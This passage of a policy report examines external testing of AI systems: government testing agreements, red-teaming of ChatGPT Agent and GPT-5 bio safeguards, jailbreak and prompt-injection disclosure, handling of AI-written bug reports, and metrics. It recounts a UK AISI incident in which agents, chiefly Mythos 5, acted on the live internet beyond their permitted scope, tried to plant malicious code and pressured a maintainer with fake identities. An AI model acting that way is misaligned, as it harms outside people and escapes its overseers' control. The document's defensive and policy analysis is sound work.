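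The gifts are small. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, and *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) gives the same figure for a lab at the University of Washington. At $80 an hour, the tester's rate in the earlier example, $25,000 pays for about 310 hours of work. If all 18 labs received the same amount, Microsoft spent $450,000, less than one average grant from the Alignment Project. The money could still help a small lab, and the head of an AI center at IIT Madras in India expects the alliance to draw attention to local risks. But a company shouldn't describe gifts of this size as external testing of its products.

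### Direct agreements with developers

Governments do much of their own testing under agreements with individual developers. The US center announced its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. They allow the center to evaluate models before and after release and to test in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and that evaluators from other parts of government may take part. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

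These agreements can also cover research. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans to work with the US center to develop datasets and repeatable methods for adversarial testing. Microsoft will also work with UK AISI to study safeguards and how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) provides the clearest public example of what direct testing can achieve. In July 2025, the US center's staff tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and other software on a user's behalf. Early access had helped them understand its design before they attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the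 user had logged in.

The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to attackers. After further work, they produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI credits this result to the team's combined skills in ordinary cybersecurity and AI agents. A team with only one of these skills might have accepted the first conclusion and stopped. The testers reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

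UK AISI's work with OpenAI took longer, running from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings roughly every week. UK AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked them again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to engineering fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and further training of its filters. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried.

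This is OpenAI's own account, and a company is more likely to publicize a flaw it fixed in a day than one it left open for months. The account also omits the number of reports that led to no change. But it describes specifically what the testers found and what OpenAI did, and few other partnerships have published as much. One day should not become the standard deadline for fixing every finding, because retraining a filter takes longer than closing a hole in a product.

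More recent evidence favors the British institute. Transformer found that the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US center. This may reflect the difference in money and staff, though the US center may also have found flaws that nobody could publish.

OpenAI's account mentions no university in either project. A regulator that wants academics involved has to bring them in as temporary staff or make a separate agreement with the university and the developer. Suppose a health regulator asks a university to test the clinic assistant from the earlier examples, and the seller agrees to cooperate. The regulator, university and seller then have to agree on the terms below.

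### Access and secure handling

OpenAI gave UK AISI unusually deep access. Its testers could use unreleased safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed. They could also read internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI switched off individual safeguards so that the testers could test the others separately. For the clinic assistant, the university would similarly need the product as patients use it, a version without filters, and logs that show which part failed.

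The agreement should require the university to report results for the assistant both with and without its filters. A regulator that sees only the results for the finished product can't tell whether the product's safety depends on a single filter. However, a failure that appears only with the filters off may never reach a patient, and OpenAI stresses that real attackers would not have had UK AISI's advantages. The agreement should also cover later versions of the assistant.

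Deep access also makes accidents more serious. In July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on simulated computer networks, with internet access and without the developers' filters against cyber misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent took unauthorized actions on the live internet, 19 in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, who refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it.

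UK AISI's staff discovered the incident three days after the behavior began and contained it within about an hour. They found it through general security monitoring, because no system monitored the evaluation as it ran. The agents' instructions did not prohibit misusing the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the task also led the agent to infer that it had to exceed the permitted scope to succeed.

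Two of the 19 actions involved an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI (2026), UK AISI told the company on August 3, six days after discovering the incident. OpenAI also disclosed that Irregular, a private testing firm, had accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet. A model then broke into a real website whose address happened to match the fictional target's. OpenAI said it would review its terms for outside testing, including internet access, isolation, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and how quickly testers must report an incident.

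A university lab without a security team might have taken much longer than three days to notice. The regulator should therefore run the riskiest tests on its own systems and let academics design them and study the results. The agreement should name the person who may approve internet access, require live monitoring, and set a deadline for telling the developer and anyone affected about an accident. Twenty-four hours would be reasonable, even if the first notice contains little detail.

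Testers of the clinic assistant should use invented patient records. They rarely need real ones to find out whether the assistant would leak them, and a successful test with invented records can't cause a privacy breach.

### Publication and conflicts of interest

Academics need to publish, and the public benefits when they do. As in a good safe harbor, the university should have the right to publish after a fixed period, such as 90 days. Before then, the seller could ask the university to remove patient data or details that would help an attacker, but should not control the conclusions. If the two disagree about what is dangerous, someone outside both organizations should decide.

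The university's right to publish should not depend on the regulator's consent. A government can change its mind about publication, as the US center's recent history shows, and a university with this right can continue publishing if that happens. The agreement should also commit the university to publish results that favor the product, because otherwise the published record will make products look worse than they are.

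Conflicts of interest are common because the people who know these systems best have often worked for the companies that make them. Emily Tseng, who leads the University of Washington lab that received Microsoft's gift, joined the university in spring 2026 after a fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to the company's AI safety work. This is a normal academic career and no sign of wrongdoing, but a regulator seeking an independent tester for a Microsoft product would need to know about both the fellowship and the gift.

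Excluding everyone with ties to AI developers would leave too few qualified testers. It is more practical to have researchers declare any employment with, funding from or shares in developers over the past three years, and to have those with close ties to one developer test another company's product. The university should make the same declaration, since a department that depends on a developer's money may pressure researchers who receive none of it.

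### Students, foreign nationals and the length of funding

Much university research depends on students, many of them from abroad. The Alignment Project accepts researchers from anywhere, subject to checks on applicants. The rules on who can test unreleased models can be stricter. Classified work in the US normally requires a security clearance, and foreign nationals are rarely eligible for one.

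Export controls can cause problems even for unclassified work. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. Transformer reports that the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. Such controls could bar foreign nationals on a lab's team from working on a model halfway through a test. The rules generally exempt research that its authors are free to publish, so a university that accepts a secrecy clause may lose the exemption as well as the freedom to publish.

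One solution is to divide the work. Students and foreign researchers can develop methods on public models, and a small team with the necessary permissions can apply them to unreleased ones. No student's thesis should depend on results that a company or government could keep secret.

Funding often ends too soon for a university to build a team. The Alignment Project expects most grants to last 6 to 24 months, with one year as the default, while a doctorate usually takes at least three. It pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on progress, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A large university can wait for the money more easily than a small nonprofit with salaries to pay. UK AISI's standard agreement is also non-negotiable, and successful applicants had a week to sign it, so a university that objected to a clause had little choice but to accept it or give up the grant.

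Research labs cannot count on another round of grants. In February 2026, UK AISI planned to open a second round that summer. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A regulator that wants a testing partner should fund a core team for three to five years and pay a separate fee for each test, whether or not the team finds a flaw.

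### A duty to act on findings

Good tests achieve little if nobody has to respond to them. Transformer points out that neither federal officials nor the leading AI companies are legally required to listen to the US center. The center seems to have tested the technology only days before the administration restricted Mythos and Fable, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, though it appears to have more influence within its government.

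The bills under discussion in Congress would only partly change this. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million and require leading developers to hire licensed auditors, but not to follow their recommendations.

A partnership agreement can contractually require the seller of the clinic assistant to fix each serious flaw by an agreed date or explain in writing why it won't, and to let the university test the fix. The regulator may also find a problem inconvenient, so it should have a duty to record what it decided about each serious finding and who decided it. If the seller refuses to fix a flaw that could injure patients, the agreement should allow the regulator to warn the clinics.

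### The US center's independence

In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ExecutiveGov quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Alongside its work on evaluations, the Department of Commerce asked the center to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The center therefore has a reason to avoid embarrassing the American companies whose interests it promotes abroad.

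The center became CAISSI in the fall of 2026. Its new full name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely resembles the 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the new name probably matters little. Other events that year affected its independence more:

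- **April.** The White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to hostility toward Anthropic, where he had worked.
- **May.** The Commerce Department took down its announcement of the agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft less than a week after publishing it, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported.
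- **June.** An executive order told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Officials then told the center to stop publishing its evaluations.
- **July.** Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The head of NIST became acting director.
- **October.** The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information.

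Testing continued after the order on publication. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that the center would probably keep evaluating models internally. The center also still published some reports. Its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, and in July it and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. By November, however, ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

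The government says it is moving the officials to improve coordination. A White House official told The Information that, because of problems working with the Commerce Department, the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. This reason has some merit, since the center had only a peripheral role in the decisions about Mythos and Fable. Supporters of the move also think it could bring the center more prominence and money.

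Secrecy has a national security rationale, because a detailed report on what a model can do in a cyberattack might help an attacker or a foreign competitor. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting American technological advantages from foreign adversaries among the order's aims. These concerns justify withholding some details, but not keeping every report secret.

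Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. The objections come from both parties. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported a larger role for the National Security Agency but asked the administration to let the center publish its reports where possible, arguing that they help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked why the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration, in its own AI Action Plan, had told it to study. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes a letter in which five Democratic senators called the government's standards for judging models opaque.

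There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But outsiders would have trouble detecting a change if the center no longer publishes, which is the strongest part of the critics' case.

A testing body can be close to political leaders and still speak openly. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Yet UK AISI published a long account of its own testing failure within days of the incident. A country setting up such a body should worry less about the body's ties to government than about whether its leaders can publish without permission and whether a politician can dismiss them for an unwelcome result.

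A law could give the director a fixed term and require the center to list every evaluation it completes, with a reason for any report it withholds. If several partner universities can also repeat the center's tests on released models and publish the results, a government can't suppress the findings by giving an order to one office.

### Developer money in a public fund

OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, or about a fifth. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also support the fund, together with governments and charities.

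Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, called the companies' support "invaluable", and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that people have to trust AI before the country can benefit fully from it (both in Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*). It is also arguably fair for developers to help pay for making AI systems safe, since they profit from those systems. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports OpenAI's assurance that its contribution will affect how many projects the fund can support, but not which ones are chosen.

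The case against accepting OpenAI's contribution is that UK AISI tests OpenAI's models while running a fund that would lose a fifth of its money if OpenAI withdrew. Even if OpenAI never asks for favors, staff may hesitate to support a project that would embarrass a major donor. The fund's rules also allow each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". This may only mean that funders choose where their own contributions go. Even then, a developer could use its share to favor research that suits its products, and applicants would have no way of knowing.

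The risk is fairly small while the fund pays for general research on defenses, because a company has little to fear from a better theory of training. It would be much larger if the same fund paid universities to look for flaws in named products. For that work, a government should use only public money or put all the companies' contributions into one pool before selection begins. Companies should not be allowed to score applications, and they should commit their money for several years so that none can withdraw it after a bad result.

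## Receiving, sorting and passing on reports

A program can attract excellent reports and still fail if nobody deals with them. In October 2025, the AI safety researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model would give step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

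### From submission to publication

Software companies usually handle reports through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor fixes the flaw, and the two then make it public. Five cybersecurity bodies from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK describe the process in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a different body from the AI testing center CAISI.)

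The table applies the process, with some additions for AI, to the earlier report that an instruction hidden in an email made the clinic assistant leak a patient's records in 12 of 20 tries. The company selling the assistant rents the underlying model from a larger developer.

| Step | Who is responsible | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | The seller's reports team | Reply within three business days and give the report a number |
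| Reproduction | The seller's engineers, with the tester's help | Repeat the attack often enough to estimate how often it works |
| Severity | The seller, with an outside appeal | Give a grade and the reasons for it |
| Notice to others | The seller, or a coordinator if the seller won't | Tell the model's developer and other affected companies |
| Fix | Whoever controls the faulty part | Stop the leak first, then deal with the cause |
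| Retest | The tester and the engineers | Try the original attack and new versions of it |
| Publication | The seller and the tester together | Tell the clinics and the public what happened |

The joint guide suggests acknowledging reports within two or three business days. It also recommends keeping them out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* warns US agencies that a reporter who hears nothing may assume nobody will fix the flaw, and publish it to force a fix. But some developers may prefer not to reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who fear that a record showing a developer knew of a risk could help someone prove negligence in court.

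If the seller's engineers repeat the attack 20 times and it works 9 times instead of 12, chance could easily explain the difference. If the attack never works, something has probably changed, such as the model version, and the engineers should ask the tester before closing the report.

The seller also has a reason to understate the flaw's severity. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers. Even with these contacts, he finds that developers listen but dispute severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee action. He and Barton-Cooper propose letting testers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include the case in published statistics.

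Grades also need a date, because a jailbreak can become less serious as other tools improve. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks is based partly on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool did would have been serious at the time, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

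The seller can't repair the model it rents, so it has to report flaws to the model's developer, which should then warn its other customers. It is less clear who should warn competing developers. *Policy Pulse* describes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". The tester could contact the other developers, but the nondisclosure agreements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties don't make clear whether participants may. Anthropic has better terms for reports of cyber jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model. Anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement and can also tell other affected companies about the jailbreak, though Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

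The model's developer can train it to resist the attack, and the seller can stop the assistant from sending records to any address the clinic hasn't approved. The seller's change is probably faster, and it still protects patients when someone invents a new attack. The joint guide also tells vendors to look for similar flaws and to report recurring kinds to senior managers.

The guide recommends letting the researcher check the fix. With an AI system, the tester should try new versions of the attack as well as the original, and the seller should check that the assistant still answers ordinary emails. They should repeat both checks when the model changes.

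Finally, the seller and the tester publish an advisory that anyone can read without logging in. The guide opposes blanket nondisclosure agreements and "silent fixes", which vendors release without mentioning the vulnerability. Customers are less likely to install an update if they don't know why it matters. This argument is weaker for an AI model that runs on the developer's computers, since the developer can update it for everyone at once. But the clinics still need to know that their patients' records may have leaked.

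### The 2025 proposal for shared disclosure

In ordinary disclosure, the finder has to work out which companies to contact. A 2025 paper by 34 authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed giving most of that work to a shared institution. Two of the authors summarize the plan: Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. It has three parts:

- **A standard report.** The finder identifies the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. For harmful or biased output, the finder should also give statistics on how often it appears.
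- **A reporting program at each developer.** Developers would protect good-faith researchers, pay bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws, and let people report anonymously. Many offer only an email address, which makes it hard to track a report or discuss a fix with an anonymous finder.
- **A Disclosure Coordination Center.** The center would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including model developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies. It would inform the public after a delay, and handle requests to extend the delay.

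Software already has such coordinators. The best known, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, has accepted reports and coordinated fixes among vendors since 1988. A coordinator for AI would have less reason than a developer to play down a flaw, and could warn the developer's competitors so that the finder wouldn't have to contact each one. But passing on a report doesn't oblige anyone to fix the flaw, and a collection of reports on unfixed flaws would attract thieves.

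### FLARE-AI's single form

FLARE-AI, released as a demonstration in July 2026, puts part of the plan into practice. To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations in the summer of 2025. They identified five problems:

1. **Channels are hard to find and understand.** Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, and researchers often couldn't tell what would happen to a report after they sent it.
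2. **Scopes and categories differ.** Some systems accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and they classify the same harm in different ways.
3. **Forms miss details that staff need.** For example, most ask for a model's name but not its version or how the tester reached it. Only two ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or plans to do so soon, although this affects how urgent it is.
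4. **Recipients rarely share reports.** There is little evidence that developers tell competitors about a flaw, and there seems to be no common format that would let computers exchange reports.
5. **There is little guidance on illegal material.** Only one of the 12 systems offers guidance on sexual images of children, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence.

FLARE-AI's form starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. The other answers determine which questions follow. A tester reporting the clinic leak would see questions about attackers, which someone reporting biased appointments might not need.

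The tester then names the affected system, and FLARE-AI suggests recipients, such as the system's developer, CERT/CC and public databases of AI incidents. The software produces one report that both people and computers can read. The tester can download the report, choose who should get it, or send it to nobody. By default, FLARE-AI does not keep a copy.

CERT/CC already has a procedure for these reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC experts will review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also assign the flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability.

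FLARE-AI could save researchers a lot of work by delivering their flaw reports to multiple organizations. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. At launch, however, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them.

There is also little evidence on the form's use. Security researchers filled in early versions for flaws they had already found. They came across ambiguous terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option, and the designers fixed these problems. But nobody appears to have measured whether the form leads to more reports, faster sorting or better coordination.

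### Short forms and detailed ones

Testers want short forms, but recipients want detail. The forms in the 12 systems range from 7 to 53 fields. The table compares five of these systems with FLARE-AI by how many kinds of information each form covers, as counted in the survey.

| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | 4 | 7 | 11 |
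| Anthropic, vulnerability reports | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| OECD | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

MITRE, a US research nonprofit, has by far the longest form, but it covers fewer kinds of information than the OECD's 29-field form. FLARE-AI covers the most information but requires only six answers, so someone in a hurry can still submit a report, though a less useful one.

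Developers could shorten their own forms further. If a user reports a flaw from inside a product, the software can attach the model's version and settings automatically. Staff can ask for more details once they have decided the report is plausible, and by then the tester will know that somebody is reading the answers.

A sponsor should not use a long form to keep out bad reports. An AI model can fill in 53 fields in seconds, so the form would mainly deter people.

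### Floods of AI-written reports

The clearest evidence of this problem comes from ordinary software. In spring 2026, GitHub started requiring a working demonstration of each flaw, because more and more reports showed no security impact. It still welcomed AI tools, as long as researchers checked the results. But the queue of reports kept growing, and GitHub restructured its bug bounty in July.

For reports submitted from July 27, GitHub's public program pays $250 to $10,000, depending on severity, and its permanent invitation-only program pays $1,000 to more than $30,000 (GitHub, 2026). The public program previously paid $20,000 to more than $30,000 for critical findings, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Researchers without a good enough record on HackerOne can submit only a limited number of reports, up to four at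 first.

GitHub wants researchers to earn more by "submitting better", but they still have some reason to collect minor flaws. Seven low-severity findings, which earn only $1,750 in total, are enough to qualify for an invitation, and after that a researcher's rewards are at least three times as high.

Google went further and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty on October 1, 2026. It blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as quoted by Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google had asked for stronger proof in March, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), but that evidently wasn't enough. The company still accepts reports about the program's software supply chain and promises an update in early 2027.

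Google's freeze on its open-source bug bounty does not cover its separate AI bounty, which takes reports of flaws closely linked to AI products (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

Extra invalid reports raise the cost of finding each valid one. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports a year, spends $150 checking each one, and finds that 30 are valid. It spends $150,000, or $5,000 per valid report. If the volume triples and there are still only 30 valid reports, it spends $450,000, or $15,000 per valid report. These figures leave out rewards and repairs. Valid reports also wait longer, because staff have to read an average of 100 reports to find each one.

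Sponsors have several ways to reduce the cost:

| Remedy | What it mainly stops | Whom it may wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable entry fee | Reports sent in the faint hope of a reward | People who can't pay, or who want to stay anonymous |
| Reputation limit | Large numbers of reports from one account | Newcomers with several findings |
| Required proof | Reports of imaginary flaws | Testers with rare failures, or ones too dangerous to demonstrate |
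| Invitation-only program | Nearly all unwanted reports | Ordinary users and unknown experts |
| Automated sorting | Duplicates and obvious errors | Testers with unusual findings |

An entry fee works because an AI-written report costs its sender almost nothing. A sender with a 1% chance of earning $250 can expect $2.50 per report. If the sponsor required a $10 deposit and refunded it only for valid reports, that sender would lose an average of $9.90 of the deposit per report and would probably stop. A tester with a 50% chance can expect $125 and would lose an average of only $5 of the deposit. But it is hard to justify charging someone who wants to warn a company about a dangerous product, so fees should apply only to paid bounties, if at all.

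Reputation limits are easier to justify. Suppose the 2,000 extra reports in the example come from 200 new accounts that send ten each. A limit of four reports per new account would cut the extra reports to 800 and lower the cost per valid report from $15,000 to $9,000. The limit works less well if one person can open many accounts.

Automated sorting could save more money but might miss serious flaws. Suppose a sorter costs $5 per report, passes 27 of the 30 valid reports, and rejects 80% of the others. Staff then read only 621 reports, and the total cost falls to about $108,000, or $4,000 per valid report, which is less than before the flood. But the sorter has rejected three valid reports, and one of them might be the most serious of the year. If staff checked 100 rejected reports at random, they would have only about a one-in-eight chance of finding any of the three. They would learn more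 by regularly running old reports known to be valid through the sorter.

Even perfect sorting does not ensure that flaws get fixed. The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for reports of flaws in open-source software, suspended its rewards in spring 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that discovery had outgrown the capacity to fix flaws. A sponsor in that position needs more engineers, because its existing ones couldn't finish the repairs even if the reports were better sorted.

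The same economics apply to reports of AI flaws, because a model can invent a jailbreak transcript as easily as a software bug. A transcript alone proves little, but a developer can easily run the reported prompt again on the same model. It needs to do this many times, because an attack that works on one try in ten has a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row, but only a 0.5% chance of failing 50 times in a row. A person or a well-tested AI judge then has to decide whether the output is harmful, because a software test can't settle that.

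An AI system that sorts reports is also exposed to the attacks in them. A report of a prompt injection contains a working attack, which might get the system to approve the report or leak others. The system should therefore have no access to other reports and no authority to make payments.

Some of GitHub's rules would not suit an AI developer. GitHub usually treats a prompt injection as the user's responsibility if the user chose to give the AI tool the untrusted content. This rule could exclude the clinic assistant's leak, because the clinic chose to let the assistant read its email. Reading email from strangers is the assistant's job, so its seller should accept the report.

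Invitation-only programs also exclude more people who could report useful findings in AI than in ordinary software. A nurse with no record on HackerOne may be the first to notice a dangerous answer. A developer can restrict paid reports by reputation and check them with automatic reruns, while keeping an unpaid channel open to everyone for reports of serious harm. Even where dangerous knowledge justifies a private program, outsiders who find a related flaw by chance need somewhere to report it.

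### Publishing a flaw that has no complete fix

Many jailbreaks and prompt injections have no complete fix, so testers who must wait for one before publishing might never be able to publish. The joint guide recommends setting time frames in advance. It also warns that a long delay doesn't necessarily reduce the risk, because attackers may find the flaw themselves, and that leaks become more likely as more parties know about it. When a flaw affects several developers, it is therefore safest to tell them all at once and set a common publication date.

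The parties can publish different details at different times. Customers should learn that a flaw exists as soon as they can protect themselves. For example, the clinics could turn off automatic replies on the first day, even if the model's developer needs months to retrain it. *Policy Pulse* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it disclosed in its safety document that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks.

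Researchers can publish a general account of the attack, including how often it worked and on which models, once the developer has reduced the risk or a fixed period such as 90 days has passed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose similar terms for bounties, with exceptions that let participants inform governments and other affected developers.

The exact attack should stay private for as long as it works on models that people use. For models that anyone can download, this could be a long time, because the developer can't update copies that others already have. Instructions that would help someone build a weapon should never become public, but a trusted body such as UK AISI can keep the attack and use it to test later models.

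Publishing even a general description of a flaw can help attackers. The danger is small for jailbreaks, since attackers already assume that most models have some, but greater for an unusual flaw in a particular product. A developer may therefore have a good reason to ask for more time, but it should have to explain that reason to a coordinator and say what it is doing in the meantime. Otherwise developers can use the lack of a fix as an excuse for secrecy. Being unable to fix a flaw should make it more urgent, and Anthropic's draft scale allows a higher severity grade when no fix is likely soon.

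Developers may also give up on a fix too early. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's view that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. If the developer still can't stop the attack by the deadline, it should say so in the advisory and tell customers which tasks they shouldn't give the model.

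## Measuring whether a program finds more

At the end of a year, a sponsor can count how many attacks testers tried, how many worked and how many flaws its engineers fixed. The largest of these counts are usually the least useful for deciding whether to keep paying for the program.

### From attempts to harm avoided

Suppose the company that sells the clinic assistant spends $100,000 on outside testing in a year. The table gives invented results, starting with the outcome that is easiest to count and ending with the one that matters most.

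| Outcome | Count | Cost of each | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | $10 | Whether anything worked |
| Successes | 400 | $250 | How many used the same weakness |
| Distinct flaws | 25 | $4,000 | How much harm each could do |
| Severe flaws | 8 | $12,500 | Whether anyone fixed them |
| Severe flaws fixed | 5 | $20,000 | Whether the company would have fixed them anyway |
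| Harm avoided | Unknown | Unknown | |

The company could truthfully say this program cost $250 per success or $20,000 per severe flaw fixed. Successes count as one flaw if a single fix would stop them all. The number of severe flaws fixed is probably the best outcome to report, because it is the last one on the list that a company can count directly.

Researchers who build automated testers have started to report more than successes. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses six measures:

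- unique confirmed flaws per unit of time
- the number of threat categories covered
- severity
- the share of false reports, which experts estimate from a sample
- how often a flaw reappears in repeated trials
- how much the attacks differ from known ones

These are good measures of a testing method. A sponsor judging a whole program also needs to know what happened to the flaws afterward.

The hardest part is estimating what the company would have found without the program. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) points out that a report is worth little if the company's own staff would have found the flaw before an attacker did. It is also worth little if no attacker would ever have found the flaw, or if the company would have replaced the software first. If in-house staff would have fixed two of the five severe flaws in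 time, the program should be credited with only three, at a cost of about $33,000 each.

Wang and colleagues call it "a major open question" whether the high-value bugs found through Google's bounty differed from those that internal work would have uncovered. A company could get a rough answer by keeping an unrepaired copy of its product in a closed test environment. Its engineers would fix the real product immediately, while in-house testers who had not seen the outside reports searched the copy for a few months. The externally reported flaws that these testers missed would be the program's likely contribution.

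### Why raw counts mislead

Gray Swan's 2025 contest on AI agents offered $171,800 in prizes and produced about 62,000 successes, or $2.77 per success. The later contest on indirect prompt injection offered $40,000 and produced 8,648 successes, or $4.63 per success. The later contest looks about two-thirds more expensive per success, but neither figure is the cost of finding a distinct flaw.

One attack can account for many successes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in the 2025 contest, a single template, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58% of the scenarios on one model, 50% on a second, 45% on a third and 33% on each of two others. With 44 scenarios, that is nearly 100 successes from one template. In the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates for the same model and scenario, so an attack with one word changed counted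 again.

The cost per finding depends heavily on what counts as a finding. Participants in the 2025 contest broke 22 models in 44 scenarios, or 968 combinations, at about $177 in prize money each. For the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues sorted all the attempts into 27 broad strategies, which works out to about $1,500 in prize money per strategy. Neither unit matches a distinct flaw exactly, since one fix might stop attacks in many scenarios and a broad strategy might need several fixes. These figures also leave out the cost of staff, judging and model access, and the unpaid time of participants who won nothing.

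Some reported successes are false. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test that reported many jailbreaks. The researchers read the answers and found that most were refusals that had triggered the scorer by quoting the forbidden phrase. Simple scorers of this kind catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless answers.

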